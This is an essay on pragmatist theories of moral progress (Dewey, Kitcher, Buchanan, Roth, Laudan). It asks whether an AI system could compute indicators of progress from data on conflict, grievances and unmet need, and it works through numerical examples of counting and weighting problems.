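# Measuring moral progress as problem-solving: conflict, grievances and unmet need as indicators an AI could compute

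## What does it mean to treat moral progress as problem-solving?

Moral progress is improvement in how people treat one another, the rules they live by, or what they believe to be right. The abolition of chattel slavery is a standard example. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change an improvement. In one long tradition, a society progresses when it comes nearer to an ideal, such as perfect justice or complete freedom. Pragmatists, in the tradition of Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, hold instead that moral progress consists in overcoming the problems people face. On this problem-solving view, people can recognize progress without knowing what a perfect society would look like.

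Treating moral progress as problem-solving could make it easier to measure, because troubles are easier to observe than ideals. Wars, complaints and hunger leave records, and an AI system can read far more of these than a team of researchers can. Whether a number computed from such records would track moral progress depends on what counts as a problem, and Dewey still gives the fullest account of that.

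### Dewey's account of inquiry

Dewey (1859–1952) watched the United States turn from a rural society into an urban and industrial one, with bitter conflicts between capital and labour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he believed that neither customary morality nor philosophical ethics could cope with changes on this scale. He therefore gave up the search for a supreme moral principle and looked for a method people could use to improve their value judgements.

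The method starts from Dewey's broad notion of habit. LaFollette explains in *Pragmatic Ethics* that a habit, in this sense, is an organized set of actions that a person learns from their surroundings, and that it shapes what they notice even when they are not acting on it. Someone who walks everywhere thinks of the office as twenty minutes away, while a driver thinks of it as five. Moral habits work the same way, so a considerate colleague sees that a decision will hurt somebody when an indifferent one may never notice. Because habits run below awareness, they save effort but can also outlive the circumstances that made them useful.

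Inquiry begins when a habit stops working. Conditions may have changed so that the habit now has disturbing results, or groups with different customs may have come into contact and got in each other's way. People feel unease, frustration or anger before they can say what is wrong. They then try to describe the problem, imagine remedies, and predict what each would do. They act on the remedy that looks best, live with the results, and judge whether they are satisfactory. If the remedy disappoints them, they may try another or conclude that they had misdescribed the problem.

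An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the sequence. A woman who eats ice cream out of habit notices she gets stomach aches and discovers she is lactose intolerant. She could give up ice cream, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. After considering side effects and taste, she chooses the lactose-free kind. Her judgement is confirmed if she enjoys it and the aches stop.

The example depends on a distinction between valuing and evaluation. Valuing something means liking it or being drawn to it. Evaluating it means judging whether it is worth valuing, given what it takes to get it and what follows from having it. For Dewey, to make a value judgement is to claim that if someone did a certain thing, certain consequences would follow and people would value them. The claim can turn out to be wrong because the consequences may not follow, or people may not value them when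 they do. Dewey concluded that people can test value judgements by experience, much as scientists test hypotheses.

Inquiry can also change what people want. Suppose a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log she could use to cross it is narrow, her balance is poor, and there is a hungry-looking bear on the far side. She may decide that the lake is not worth the trouble. People also don't bring settled priorities to every decision. A man who normally puts durability and price before style may reverse the order when he buys a suit for job interviews. This poses a difficulty for computing progress, because an index that combines several kinds of trouble with the same weights for every country and decade fixes their priority in advance, and Dewey thought people could settle priorities only in the situation itself.

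### Progress from a problem and progress towards a goal

Dewey illustrated his view of progress with a physician, who treats patients using knowledge of actual cases of good and ill health and their causes. That knowledge is enough to tell that a patient is breathing more easily than yesterday. Comparing every patient to the same picture of perfect health would not tell the doctor how to heal them. Medicine manages without a universally agreed definition of health.

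The reasoning is sound but incomplete. We can rank one state above another without defining a best possible state, just as we can say seven is larger than five although there is no largest whole number. But we still have to judge which changes are improvements. The doctor assumes that easier breathing is one. If a treatment clears the lungs but damages the kidneys, the doctor must also decide which matters more. Both judgements are necessary even without a picture of perfect health.

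Dewey also argued that each success changes the situation and brings new wants and difficulties, so a society can make progress while its list of open problems grows. On his account, progress therefore depends on whether people overcame the particular troubles they had, not on whether the total number of problems fell.

*A method for moral progress*, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2022), describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to". It draws on three historical cases: the abolition of chattel slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. The phrase fits these cases well because campaigners could, for example, object to slavery without first agreeing on what a just society would look like.

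Moral realists reject this picture. They hold that some moral truths do not depend on what anybody thinks or feels, and that progress consists in discovering those truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* gives two examples. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, believes that reasoning leads people to the truth that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. Michael Huemer points to the decline of torture, murder, war and slavery over recent centuries, and argues that the best explanation of such a coherent shift is that liberal values are true. A pragmatist can accept Huemer's figures and describe the same decline as a series of problems overcome, so data on violence will not show which theory is right.

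### What morality is for

Some philosophers add that morality has one or more functions and progresses by serving them better. This is called the functional view. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden et al., 2021), a survey of the field, summarizes the version that Kitcher made prominent, in which moral norms improve as they get better at overcoming altruism failures. An altruism failure occurs when someone does not adjust their conduct to another's desires as an altruist would. This kind of improvement is usually called functional refinement, which means serving the same function more thoroughly, more reliably or with less effort.

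A person can hold the problem-solving view without the functional view, or the reverse. Dewey held the problem-solving view and denied that morality has a fixed end. Someone else could hold a functional view that includes an ideal, believing that morality exists to produce perfect harmony and ranking societies by how close they come to it. The same change may also look like progress under one function and decline under another. For the economist Friedrich Hayek, progress is the refinement of any social technology that satisfies human desires better, and trade is a leading example. But trade can also widen inequalities of wealth and status.

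Kitcher holds both views, and each supplies something the other lacks. The problem-solving view alone gives no way to tell moral problems from other problems, such as a broken pump. Morality's function identifies which problems are relevant and provides a common standard for comparing them. The functional view alone could suggest that morality will one day be finished. The problem-solving view explains why it won't be, since groups grow, conditions change, and old rules begin to fail.

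Other pragmatists define moral progress without assigning morality a single function. Amanda Roth's unit of progress is a problem overcome in a way that gives due weight to every relevant value. Rahel Jaeggi, quoted in Fuerstein's *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, sees progress as a process of "growth or enrichment" with no set destination.

### From problems to indicators

Measuring moral progress directly is difficult because people disagree about values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress discusses what the philosopher Dale Jamieson calls the naïve conception, on which progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. People don't all accept one principle of right action, so they would disagree about whether progress in this sense had occurred. There is also no direct record of goodness, whereas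 conflict and deprivation appear in news reports, court files, hospital admissions and household surveys. A program can seemingly count entries in such sources without a theory of the good, which is why the problem-solving view looks computable and its rivals do not.

The program would produce an indicator, an observable quantity that people use as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. For example, a parent who cannot see a child's infection can take the child's temperature. The validity of an indicator is the degree to which it tracks what it is meant to measure, which is different from its precision. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree can still mislead, because paracetamol lowers the fever while the infection continues.

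Validity also depends on what the indicator is supposed to show. Sauer and colleagues report that murder rates in Europe have fallen sharply since about 1450. They attribute to Kitcher, among others, a broad conception on which any morally desirable change is moral progress. On that conception, the falling rate is good evidence of moral progress. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count only changes that people bring about by exercising or improving their moral powers. They think murder declined largely because early modern states became better at keeping the peace, so for their purposes the murder rate is a poor indicator, however carefully historians have compiled it.

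The main candidates are three kinds of indicator, each corresponding to something in Dewey's description of trouble. Conflict indicators count battles, riots, protests and other clashes. They rely mostly on event data, which are records of incidents with their dates and locations that researchers usually code from news reports. Grievance indicators track signs that a person or group believes they have been wronged or denied what they are due, for example in petitions, complaints and opinion surveys. Indicators of unmet need record when a person lacks something they require to avoid serious harm, such as food or shelter, using a stated list and cutoff to define what counts.

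These three families of indicators differ greatly in how much they depend on people speaking up. A survey team can find malnutrition by weighing and measuring children, even if nobody has complained. A grievance that nobody voices is much harder to find. Oppressed people sometimes adopt the judgements of the society around them and do not protest, and Kitcher treats this most stubborn form of silence as a moral problem in its own right. None of the three families directly captures the last step of Dewey's inquiry, in which people live with a remedy and decide whether it was worth having.

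The main doubt about this approach is that something may be a problem only relative to some value. If so, anyone who chooses which problems to count has already taken a side in the disputes the approach was meant to avoid.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse raised an early form of this doubt in a review of Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939). Dewey had called a desire reasonable when people form it by considering the available means and the likely consequences. Marcuse replied that the desires behind fascism could meet that standard. Dewey also expected people to revise their values once they learned that those values came from a small group's interest in keeping its privileges. Marcuse found this too optimistic, because many people outside the privileged group wanted strong protection, or enjoyed power over an enemy who could not fight back. He argued that Dewey's confidence rested on a preference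 for liberty that came before any test.

Dewey granted something close to this. He accepted that deliberation always stops at something people simply hold dear, but added that they can appraise that too on another occasion. The designer of an indicator has less freedom to reconsider what counts as the problem, because figures in a thirty-year series are comparable only if the definition of the problem stays the same.

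## What is morality for, on Kitcher's account?

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that people invented morality to deal with a lasting problem of group life, which is that they care about one another only up to a point. The book combines a history of how morality may have begun with a theory of how it improves. If he is right, people have faced the same basic problem for at least fifty thousand years, which would give an indicator of moral progress the stable definition it needs.

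### How the first rules arose

In *The Ethical Project. A Dialogue*, Mantzavinos (2012) has an imagined Kitcher begin the history with animals that lived alone and explain to a student how they could have come to live in groups. At first each animal finds its own food and fights for it when necessary. Then a few join forces and share what they win. Their success prompts others to form larger coalitions, until the coalitions have divided the territory and settled into stable communities. Members of a community can then choose partners and cooperate voluntarily on tasks.

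Living this way requires psychological altruism. Kitcher's *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012) defines a psychological altruist as an animal that brings its own wishes, emotions and intentions closer to those it perceives in another, without expecting to gain by it later. He thinks our ancestors, like today's chimpanzees and bonobos, were altruistic enough to live together but not enough to do so smoothly. One animal would ignore another because it belonged to a rival alliance, or because there was tempting food nearby. These altruism failures led to conflicts that the group had to settle. Smith's *Function and Truth in Ethics*, a critical discussion of the book, quotes a passage about chimpanzees that spend up to six hours a day huddled together when tension is high. Buchanan's *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) uses the term "social costs" for the friction, the violence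 and the effort of making peace.

Rules were an easier way to keep the peace. Kitcher thinks early humans acquired a capacity for normative guidance, which at its simplest is the ability to obey a command, including one they give themselves. It probably started with fear, when someone about to grab another's food remembered the trouble this usually caused and held back. Groups then agreed on rules and punished people who broke them. The first rules probably required sharing and forbade violence. Later groups also used awe of ancestors and gods, pride, and loyalty to the group to motivate people to obey.

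Kitcher also thinks the adults in these bands made their rules on roughly equal terms. Bands were small and had dangerous neighbours, so each band needed all its adults and had to include them all in the discussion. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, this equality lasts at least thirty-five thousand years, from the appearance of full language to the growth of larger societies.

Kitcher stresses that much of this is only a story of how things could have happened, because the evidence is too thin to show how they did. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Kitcher's later arguments need the real history. If morality began by serving some other purpose, its origin gives people no reason to put altruism failures first today. The reviewer lists several other possible purposes, such as keeping people from disgusting one another at meals or protecting the group from poisons and parasites.

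Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that people needed norms long before the date Kitcher gives. Early speakers had to be mostly truthful for language to catch on. Someone who spent time improving a hand axe, or teaching other people's children to make one, had to rely on others for food. Kitcher (2012), in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments*, answers that fifty thousand years was only a minimum age, and that altruism failures were part of all these difficulties. This answer protects his theory by making the concept of altruism failure very broad. It covers a lie, a neglected child and an unfed toolmaker, and anyone who wants to count altruism failures must find a way to recognize all of them.

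### How much altruism is enough?

Altruism varies in three ways on Kitcher's account. Intensity is the weight a person gives to another's desires, range is the set of people whose desires the person gives any weight, and scope is the set of situations in which the person does so. A woman might share food readily with her sister but never with a stranger, and stop sharing even with her sister during a famine.

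A weighted average is a simple way to express intensity. Suppose A has found some food and can either keep it or share it with B. Let w be the weight she gives to her own desires, which leaves 1 − w for his. Then:

A's overall value for an option = w × the value she would place on it alone + (1 − w) × the value she thinks B places on it

Thinking only of herself, A values keeping the food at 10 and sharing it at 4. B values these outcomes at 0 and 9. Her choice depends on w:

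| Weight on A's own desires (w) | Value of keeping | Value of sharing | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 4 | Keeps the food |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 | Keeps the food |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | Shares the food |

At a weight of 0.8, B's hunger narrows the gap between A's two options from 6 to 3, but B still gets nothing to eat.

Buchanan finds the book unclear on whether this is an altruism failure. A has failed if an altruist must give everybody's desires equal weight, but not if an altruist only has to give them some weight. Kitcher replies that equal weight is just one of many altruism profiles, his term for combinations of intensity, range and scope. On his account, an altruism failure is a lack of responsiveness to others, and communities have to work out which profiles to encourage. In a band that has agreed to share its food, A has plainly fallen short.

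That is a reasonable reply to Buchanan, but it leaves a computer program without a threshold. The program couldn't infer A's weight from her behaviour either, because she keeps the food at a weight of 0.8 and also at a weight of 1, where B's hunger counts for nothing. The calculation also assumes that her desires and his are on the same scale. Her behaviour doesn't show whether the right figure for B's interest in sharing is 9 or 18, and if it were 18, she would share at any weight below 0.75.

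Some desires have no claim on other people. If B wanted to beat A and take all the food, A would not be failing B by refusing. Kitcher therefore separates endorsable desires, which members of a group can agree to support, from contaminated ones, which they cannot. He thinks groups drew this line by negotiation and first endorsed desires for food, water, shelter and safety. An indicator based on endorsable desires would depend on who took part in the negotiation.

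Many contemporaries of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker, denied that ignoring a slave's desires was an altruism failure at all, so a count of the failures his society recognized would have left out some of the worst. Woolman himself felt uneasy when his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of a slave. He did as he was told, regretted it, and spent most of his adult life opposing slavery. Rottschaefer (2012), in *The Moral Realism of Pragmatic Naturalism*, suggests that Woolman was responding to something observable, namely violence that his community already condemned when the victims were free. If so, researchers could look for unrecognized failures by comparing how a society reacts to the same injury when different people suffer it.

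### New functions and functional refinement

Solving one problem tends to create others. Once a group wants everyone to have enough food, it has a reason to produce more, so people divide the work and store supplies for hard times. Specialized work takes training, and people come to value qualities such as diligence and courage. Trade with a neighboring band requires rules that protect outsiders, at least while the trading lasts. In time, besides food and safety, people want to develop their talents and contribute to their society, and helping them do so becomes a further function of morality.

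Kitcher compares this with transport. People first wanted to reach more places, faster and more easily. Cars helped, but they created a need for roads, signals, driver training and insurance. Moral progress is similarly functional refinement, and it covers new functions as well as old ones. A society makes this kind of progress if it extends a rule against violence to cover servants, or finds a way to settle in a day disputes that used to take a year.

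Functions can also conflict. Faster cars can make roads more dangerous, and a society that helps its most talented members flourish may become less equal. Kitcher thinks communities must decide together how much weight each function deserves in their circumstances, and that no expert can decide for them. He rejects both the strict rule that a change is progress only if no function suffers and the very lax rule that it is progress as long as some function improves, whatever happens to the rest. His theory therefore has no formula for combining measures of different functions. A program could calculate that more people had enough to eat while fewer could choose their work, but not whether this was progress overall.

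### Buchanan's dilemma

Kitcher describes the original function of morality in two ways, which Buchanan argues are not equivalent. Sometimes the function is to reduce the social costs of altruism failures (the cost reading), and sometimes it is to remedy altruism failures whether or not they have social costs (the failure reading).

The cost reading and the failure reading have different implications for repressive rule. Suppose a small elite takes most of the food and severely punishes anyone who objects. If the punishments stop people quarrelling over food, then morality fulfils its function on the cost reading. But Kitcher denies that such a regime is moral progress, or even part of the ethical project, because it treats the symptoms of altruism failure without remedying the failures themselves. His position makes sense only on the failure reading.

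Buchanan also explains how Kitcher could have moved from one reading to the other without noticing. In the early bands, the two readings had the same practical result because every adult could threaten to stop cooperating. In the food example, a completely selfish A gains 6 by keeping the food. If B can start a quarrel in which A would lose more than 6, A will share. Once a ruler punishes B for quarrelling, B can no longer make that threat, and A loses her reason to share. So when hierarchy replaced equality, people could avoid the social costs of altruism failures without remedying the failures themselves.

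Kitcher therefore faces a dilemma. He wants to explain how morality grew out of something that was not yet moral. He could start from a simple wish to avoid quarrels, which is not yet moral, but then he must explain why people went on remedying failures that no longer caused trouble. If he starts instead from a wish to take account of everyone's desires for their own sake, he can condemn repression, but that wish already looks like a moral commitment, so he would be assuming part of what he set out to explain.

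Buchanan sees two possible explanations. People may have learned to reason about their rules and come to see that everyone's desires matter, regardless of the threat each person poses. Or societies that took account of all their members may have outcompeted those that did not. He finds neither in the book. He also doubts that the members of early bands were equal, so the first rules may never have reflected everybody's wishes. Women have less power than men in many premodern societies that anthropologists have studied, and a band would have missed an exceptional hunter more than a weak one.

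Kitcher sees today's global inequality as a larger version of the problem that the early bands faced, and wants rich people to respond to the desires of the world's poorest. Buchanan replies that the rich have become very good at protecting themselves from the harms of inequality, so they have little reason to change if morality is for reducing those harms. He thinks the idea of human rights gives them a better reason, since people have these rights simply because they are human, regardless of what they can offer or threaten.

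Smith thinks Kitcher is committed to something close to the view that morality's function is to remedy only those altruism failures that would interfere with cooperation. On that view, a rule to relieve animal pain wherever it occurs would not serve that function, because people ignore a vast amount of animal pain without cooperating any less. Smith's example of relations between men and women is more troubling for anyone designing an indicator. If women believed that men had accepted them as equals, they might press for fewer changes, and men could keep more of their power. This belief would then improve cooperation while delaying equality. A survey of such a society would find little conflict and admirable attitudes.

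### Kitcher's replies

Kitcher says that Buchanan has misunderstood the concept of an altruism failure, which never included equal concern for everyone. On Kitcher's account, our ancestors' problem was their limited altruism, which often led them to ignore one another's wishes and frustrate one another's plans. Social tension was a symptom of this condition, which he compares to a parasitic infection that a doctor has to treat at its source. The early bands ended up attending to all their members because nothing else would have worked in their circumstances. Kitcher considers this an empirical claim about how they lived and denies that it rests on a moral assumption.

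Kitcher's reply deals with the charge that he assumed equality from the start, but it does not explain why the rulers of an unequal society should remedy altruism failures once they can suppress the resulting conflict. The most promising answer is that these failures frustrate people's desires even when nobody fights over them. For example, hungry people remain hungry when repression stops them from protesting. But the rulers can ignore that hunger with little harm to themselves, so it is a problem for them only if they already think that hungry people's desires matter.

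Buchanan complained that Kitcher's book hardly discusses moral reasoning, and Kitcher agrees that he should have shown people defending and criticizing proposals as well as voicing their wishes. But he does not accept that he must explain how each advance came about, because his aim was to say what moral progress consists in, which he regards as a separate task.

In a world without altruism failures, as Kitcher describes it, people would sometimes go without what they wanted, but they would understand the reasons and identify with them. This standard is much more demanding than an absence of conflict. It would be hard to test with a questionnaire, because people who have heard good reasons and people who have learned to expect very little may both say they accept their treatment.

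### Will today's remedies still work?

For Kitcher, a moral statement is true if people would adopt the matching rule in the course of making progress and keep it through all further progress. Braddock and Rosenberg doubt that any rule would last that long. Just as a polar bear's white coat helps it in the snow but makes it conspicuous when the snow melts, a rule that remedies altruism failures today may stop doing so when circumstances change. If a new source of energy ended scarcity, they argue, altruism failures would hardly matter and the rules against them would have no function left. If scarcity were instead so extreme that two people could not both survive on the food they had, following a rule of equal shares could kill them both.

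The weighting formula gives a similar result. Suppose half the food is useless to either person, but all of it is worth 10 to whoever gets it. If A gives B's desires the same weight as her own, she values splitting the food evenly at 0, keeping it all at 5, and giving it all to B at 5. A perfectly even-handed altruist would therefore rather keep all the food or give it all away than divide it evenly.

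Kitcher uses the example of honesty to argue that some moral rules could last. As long as people live together and need information from one another, lies will tend to frustrate their aims, so some rule in favour of truthfulness will survive. Only fully self-sufficient angels could do without it. He admits that this one example does not show that other rules will last. An indicator would therefore be safer if it recorded what happens to people rather than how often they follow a particular rule.

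### More than one kind of progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell reject any definition of moral progress as the better performance of a single function, mainly because people have so often been wrong about morality. Psychologists have found many biases in how people reason and in how they cling to false beliefs, and there is no reason to think the present generation has escaped them. If we defined progress by a function we can identify today, we would build our own mistakes into the standard. Calling the definition provisional would not be enough, because it would still assume that every type of progress reduces to one.

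They prefer a revisable list of types of progress, which includes better compliance with valid moral norms, better motives and stronger virtues. The list can also include improvements in how progress comes about. They contrast the abolition of slavery in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless, with abolition in the United States, which followed a civil war that killed around 700,000 combatants. Counting only the people freed would miss this difference.

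This argument is stronger against a fixed index than against Kitcher, who expects morality to keep acquiring new functions. The designers of a fixed index would have to decide in advance which functions matter. However, Buchanan and Powell expect some readers to find the revisable list empty, because it has no unifying principle and no final version.

They also explain why unequal societies produce misleading evidence. Where women cannot get more than a basic education, few have the chance to show higher mental abilities, which seems to confirm the belief that they lack them. An AI system that learned from such a society's records could easily draw the same false conclusion.

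### What an AI system would count

On the cost reading, an AI system would count assaults, feuds and riots, and add the effort that goes into preventing and settling them, including the work of police, prisons, courts and mediators. A state that kept order with an enormous police force would therefore score badly, but one that frightened people into silence with little effort would still score well.

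On the failure reading, the system would look for people whose endorsable desires went unmet although others could have helped. It would naturally start with hunger, homelessness and physical danger, because they correspond to the first desires that Kitcher thinks groups endorsed. If people in a province went hungry, that would count against its government even if nobody protested. The system could also track whether petitions get answered, and compare how officials treat the same injury when it happens to members of different groups. Someone would first have to decide whose desires to include, which of them are endorsable, and how much of a response is enough.

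On Buchanan and Powell's view, the system would need several separate measures and no overall total. Some items on their list, such as better motives, leave few records, so the system would cover them poorly or not at all. People would also need to be able to change the list, and after each change the system would have to recalculate earlier years from the original records.

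## Can solved moral problems be counted?

In *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012), Amanda Roth treats resolved problems as the units of moral progress, without assigning morality a function. It seems possible to count these units. An AI system could list a society's problems, mark the ones people had resolved, and compare two decades or two reforms by the number resolved.

### Resolving a problem and getting over it

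Troubles can go away without anything improving, as when people forget them, get used to them, or silence whoever complained. In *Ethical Inquiry as Problem-Resolution*, Roth (2010) counts a problem as solved only if people have an adequate conception of it and their solution fits both the world and the values they endorse on reflection.

Suppose workers in a bottling plant keep fainting from the heat. The manager thinks they are shirking and dismisses anyone who faints. Soon nobody reports feeling ill, but he has neither understood the problem nor resolved it. If he understood it and closed the plant, the fainting would stop, but everyone would lose their wages, which also matter. Better ventilation and longer breaks could count as a resolution, provided the people affected would still approve after considering what they had gained and lost. The plant's record of fainting would fall to zero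 in all three cases.

Like Dewey, Roth expects people to revise their goals as they solve a problem. The manager may at first want to restore output but later accept slower production to make the work safe. A program with output as its target would then record a failure.

Some problems turn out never to have existed. Mellor (1981), in *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, recalls that the medieval scholar Oresme believed hot goat's blood could split diamonds. It can't, so he only thought he had something to explain. Moral examples are more harmful. Villagers who blame a failed harvest on witches, and kill the women they suspect, may believe that every execution solves a problem. A program that accepted their list of solved problems would count each killing as a solution. By Roth's standard the villagers have resolved nothing, because they were wrong about what ruined the harvest.

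### Two rules from the study of science

Philosophers of science have long asked when solving problems amounts to progress, and two of their answers could serve as counting rules. Under the stricter one, from the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood, scientists make progress when a new theory solves everything the old one solved and something more, so that there is "gain without any corresponding loss". Liszka (2021), in *Pragmatist Ethics*, extends the rule to social practices, although Collingwood did not think morality progressed.

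Let O be the set of problems a society had solved before a change, and N the set it has solved afterwards. The change is progress if N contains every problem in O and at least one more.

This rule doesn't require anyone to count problems or decide how much each one matters, but losing a single solution is enough to fail it. The American philosopher of science Larry Laudan thought that real theories hardly ever passed. Liszka repeats several of his examples. Newton's optics could not explain how light bends in crystals of Iceland spar, which Huygens's theory had explained. Nineteenth-century theories that treated heat as a fluid could not account for convection, although Rumford had dealt with it in the previous century. Dalton's atomic theory left unsolved many chemical problems that earlier theories of affinity had solved. If progress required gain without loss, much of what people regard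 as scientific progress would not qualify. Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, concludes that keeping every old solution is sufficient for progress but not necessary.

Political and moral changes would rarely pass either. Liszka points out that democracies decide more slowly than monarchies and have their own problems, such as gerrymandering and the tyranny of the majority. Sauer thinks many forms of moral progress have at least some regressive aspects (*Moral Teleology*).

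Laudan's alternative allows losses as long as the gains outweigh them. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, summarizes it as a system of plus and minus marks. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Problem-solving effectiveness = total weight of problems solved − total weight of problems created

For Laudan, important problems weigh more than trivial ones, and progress is an increase in effectiveness. According to Liszka, Laudan also looked at performance over time, asking whether later solutions were as successful as earlier ones and built on them, whether important problems were being solved at a steady or rising rate, and whether new difficulties stayed in proportion to solutions.

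Liszka illustrates this with the history of computers. ENIAC, an early electronic machine, weighed 30 tons and had about 17,000 vacuum tubes, which tended to burn out. The transistor did the same job in less space and with less energy. Engineers then needed so many transistors that wiring them together became a problem, which the integrated circuit solved. Each solution created a new difficulty, but engineers overcame it within years and could build on the earlier solutions. Liszka sees a similar sequence in the United States, where political rights held only by white men served as a basis for extending those rights to men of colour and eventually to women.

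Comparing ethics with engineering makes ethics look easier than it is. Engineers broadly agreed that a computer should be faster, smaller and more reliable, so they seldom had to argue about whether the transistor was a solution. People disagree more about what counts as a solution in ethics. For example, many American men saw votes for women as a problem.

Solutions are also harder to recognize in ethics than in science. For Laudan, a theory solves a problem if the theory, together with facts about the starting conditions, entails a description of whatever was puzzling, even if the theory is false. Ptolemy's astronomy, which nobody now accepts, solved the problem of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Someone can check this with pencil and paper. But a law against child labour does not entail that any child will leave the factory. Someone has to find out how many children still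 work there and decide how few is few enough for the problem to count as solved.

### From foraging to farming

Liszka tests both rules on the change from foraging to farming, which began about 13,000 years ago. The change fails Collingwood's rule. Liszka cites the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who found that foragers on the whole ate better than early farmers, had fewer infectious and parasitic diseases, and spent less time working. They also tended to live on more equal terms. The scientist Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake humans have ever made.

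The farmers do better under Laudan's rule. Growing populations would eventually have run short of wild food, and farmers could feed many more people from the same land. Their surpluses also let some of them specialize in making tools and weapons or in organizing large projects, which helped them solve later problems. On Liszka's account, farming societies came to dominate because they solved problems more effectively across a wider range of activities.

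Dominance is poor evidence of moral progress, however. Liszka lists defending their way of life among the problems the foragers could not solve, and they had to defend it against farmers. The farmers' weapons therefore solved a problem for farmers by creating one for foragers. Diamond thinks that most foragers lost their land to farmers rather than taking up farming themselves, so the spread of farming does not show that foragers preferred it. A program using only the farmers' records would count their gains in security but omit the foragers' losses.

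Later generations may not notice such losses. Koertge gives an example from chemistry. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and their theory also dealt with the essence of metals. The chemists who replaced phlogiston with oxygen had little interest in the essence of metals, so they felt no loss when they gave up the old account of it. Similarly, people born into a farming village might never list the loss of leisure among their problems, because neither they nor their parents had known anything else.

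Liszka recognizes that a society can solve practical problems by immoral means. He notes that many farming societies were authoritarian and expanded by force and cruelty, and he says that effective practices must also solve problems with their own aims and rules. He uses Kitcher's altruism failures to identify these problems. His count therefore takes much of its moral content from a theory about what morality is for, whereas Roth used no such theory. Whether farming counts as progress still depends on how the problems are weighted, since someone who cares most about feeding a large population will probably call it progress, while someone who cares most about equality probably will not.

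### One problem or three?

Before anyone can weigh problems, they have to say where one ends and the next begins, which philosophers call individuating problems. Koertge wondered how anyone could count the problems a theory solves, since it seems to solve infinitely many. Laudan replied that a theory gets credit only for states of affairs that people have already observed, and people have observed only finitely many.

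That answers the worry about infinity, but a finite total can still depend on how finely people divide the list of problems. The idea of a problem gives little guidance on where to draw the divisions. As Mellor remarks, any action can be seen as solving some problem, even if it is only how to pass the time.

Suppose one reform ends women's exclusion from work, and another makes dangerous streets safe and speeds up slow courts. If exclusion is a single problem, the second reform solves more problems, two to one. But women may have been kept out of work in three ways: schools did not train them, employers did not hire them, and colleagues harassed those who got in. If these are three problems, the first reform solves more, three to two, even though neither reform has changed.

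Weights can reverse the order again. Suppose a panel weights schooling and hiring at 2 each and harassment at 1, but unsafe streets at 4 and slow courts at 2.

| How the problems are scored | Ending women's exclusion | Fixing streets and courts | Which reform is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion as one problem, no weights | 1 | 2 | Streets and courts |
| Exclusion as three problems, no weights | 3 | 2 | Ending exclusion |
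| Exclusion as three problems, with the panel's weights | 5 | 6 | Streets and courts |

If the panel had given unsafe streets a 2 instead of a 4, the reform that ended exclusion would have won 5 to 4.

Trying every combination of weights avoids having to choose them, but the result can still depend on how the problems are listed. Suppose a program gives each problem every whole-number weight from 1 to 5. If exclusion is counted as one problem, the reform of streets and courts comes out ahead in 105 of 125 combinations, or 84 per cent. If exclusion is counted as three problems, the reform that ended it comes out ahead in 2,438 of 3,125, or 78 per cent. Either result would look robust in a report, yet they favour different reforms. The program would have to vary the list as well as the weights, and report when the ranking changes.

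Collingwood's rule holds up better here. Splitting a problem may expose a loss that a broad description had hidden, so a change that seemed to pass may no longer do so. But if a whole problem counts as solved only when all its parts are solved, splitting can never make the reverse change pass instead. However, the rule often gives no answer. It cannot rank the two reforms, because each solves something that the other leaves unsolved. A program could still use the rule to find the rare changes that bring gains and no losses, and list the gains and losses of all the others without adding them up.

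Weights could also solve the splitting problem, but the designers would have to weigh each whole problem first and then divide that weight among its parts. If women's exclusion has a weight of 5, its parts should together weigh 5, whether there are three of them or thirty. Asking people to rate each item separately doesn't achieve this. On a scale from 1 to 5, exclusion can score at most 5 as a single item, but as much as 15 if it is split into three.

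Even then, adding them up may give the wrong total. Training women as engineers does little for their employment if no firm will hire them, and a right to be hired helps untrained women less. Solving both problems may achieve more than the two solutions would separately. Overlapping problems cause the opposite error. If a colleague follows a woman home, she suffers from both workplace harassment and unsafe streets, and a program that listed her case under both headings would count it twice.

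### Deciding what matters most

Laudan admitted that his approach still needed "unambiguous criteria for individuating problems and for weighting their relative importance". He thought Bayesian methods, which represent strength of belief as probabilities, might help but generally raised more questions than they answered. He called the result a sketch of a model.

Liszka tries to fill in part of the sketch. On his account a problem is more salient, and deserves more weight, the more of seven features it has:

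- It threatens lives or a people's whole way of life.
- It makes cooperation harder.
- Different groups or communities share it.
- Other practices depend on the one that has gone wrong.
- It affects many people.
- It is happening now or is about to happen.
- It is difficult to solve.

Mass unemployment has nearly all of them. He compares the list to how health officials rank diseases. Heart disease comes first, with about 9.4 million deaths worldwide. Eczema ranks much lower because it does not kill, even though as many as 18 per cent of Americans may have it.

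A program could apply this list, but the result would often be unjust. Suppose a town bars the children of a small religious minority from its schools. The ban affects few people, all in one group, and the rest of the town gets along as well as before. It might score 2, for being current and hard to change. A fuel shortage that disrupted work and travel across the region could easily score 4. The list also has its own version of the splitting problem, because a trouble that affects many people usually affects several groups too, so it tends to score twice for its size.

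Liszka would presumably object to the town's ban, because he follows Kitcher in calling an arrangement regressive when it shuts some people out of goods that others enjoy. But that objection comes from a moral theory about who should have access to those goods, not from the seven features.

He also quotes Kitcher's view that standards of significance change with the conditions of human life. If the designers scored each period by its own standards, they could not compare the totals. If they scored every period by today's standards, they would be treating present opinion as the correct basis for judging all earlier societies.

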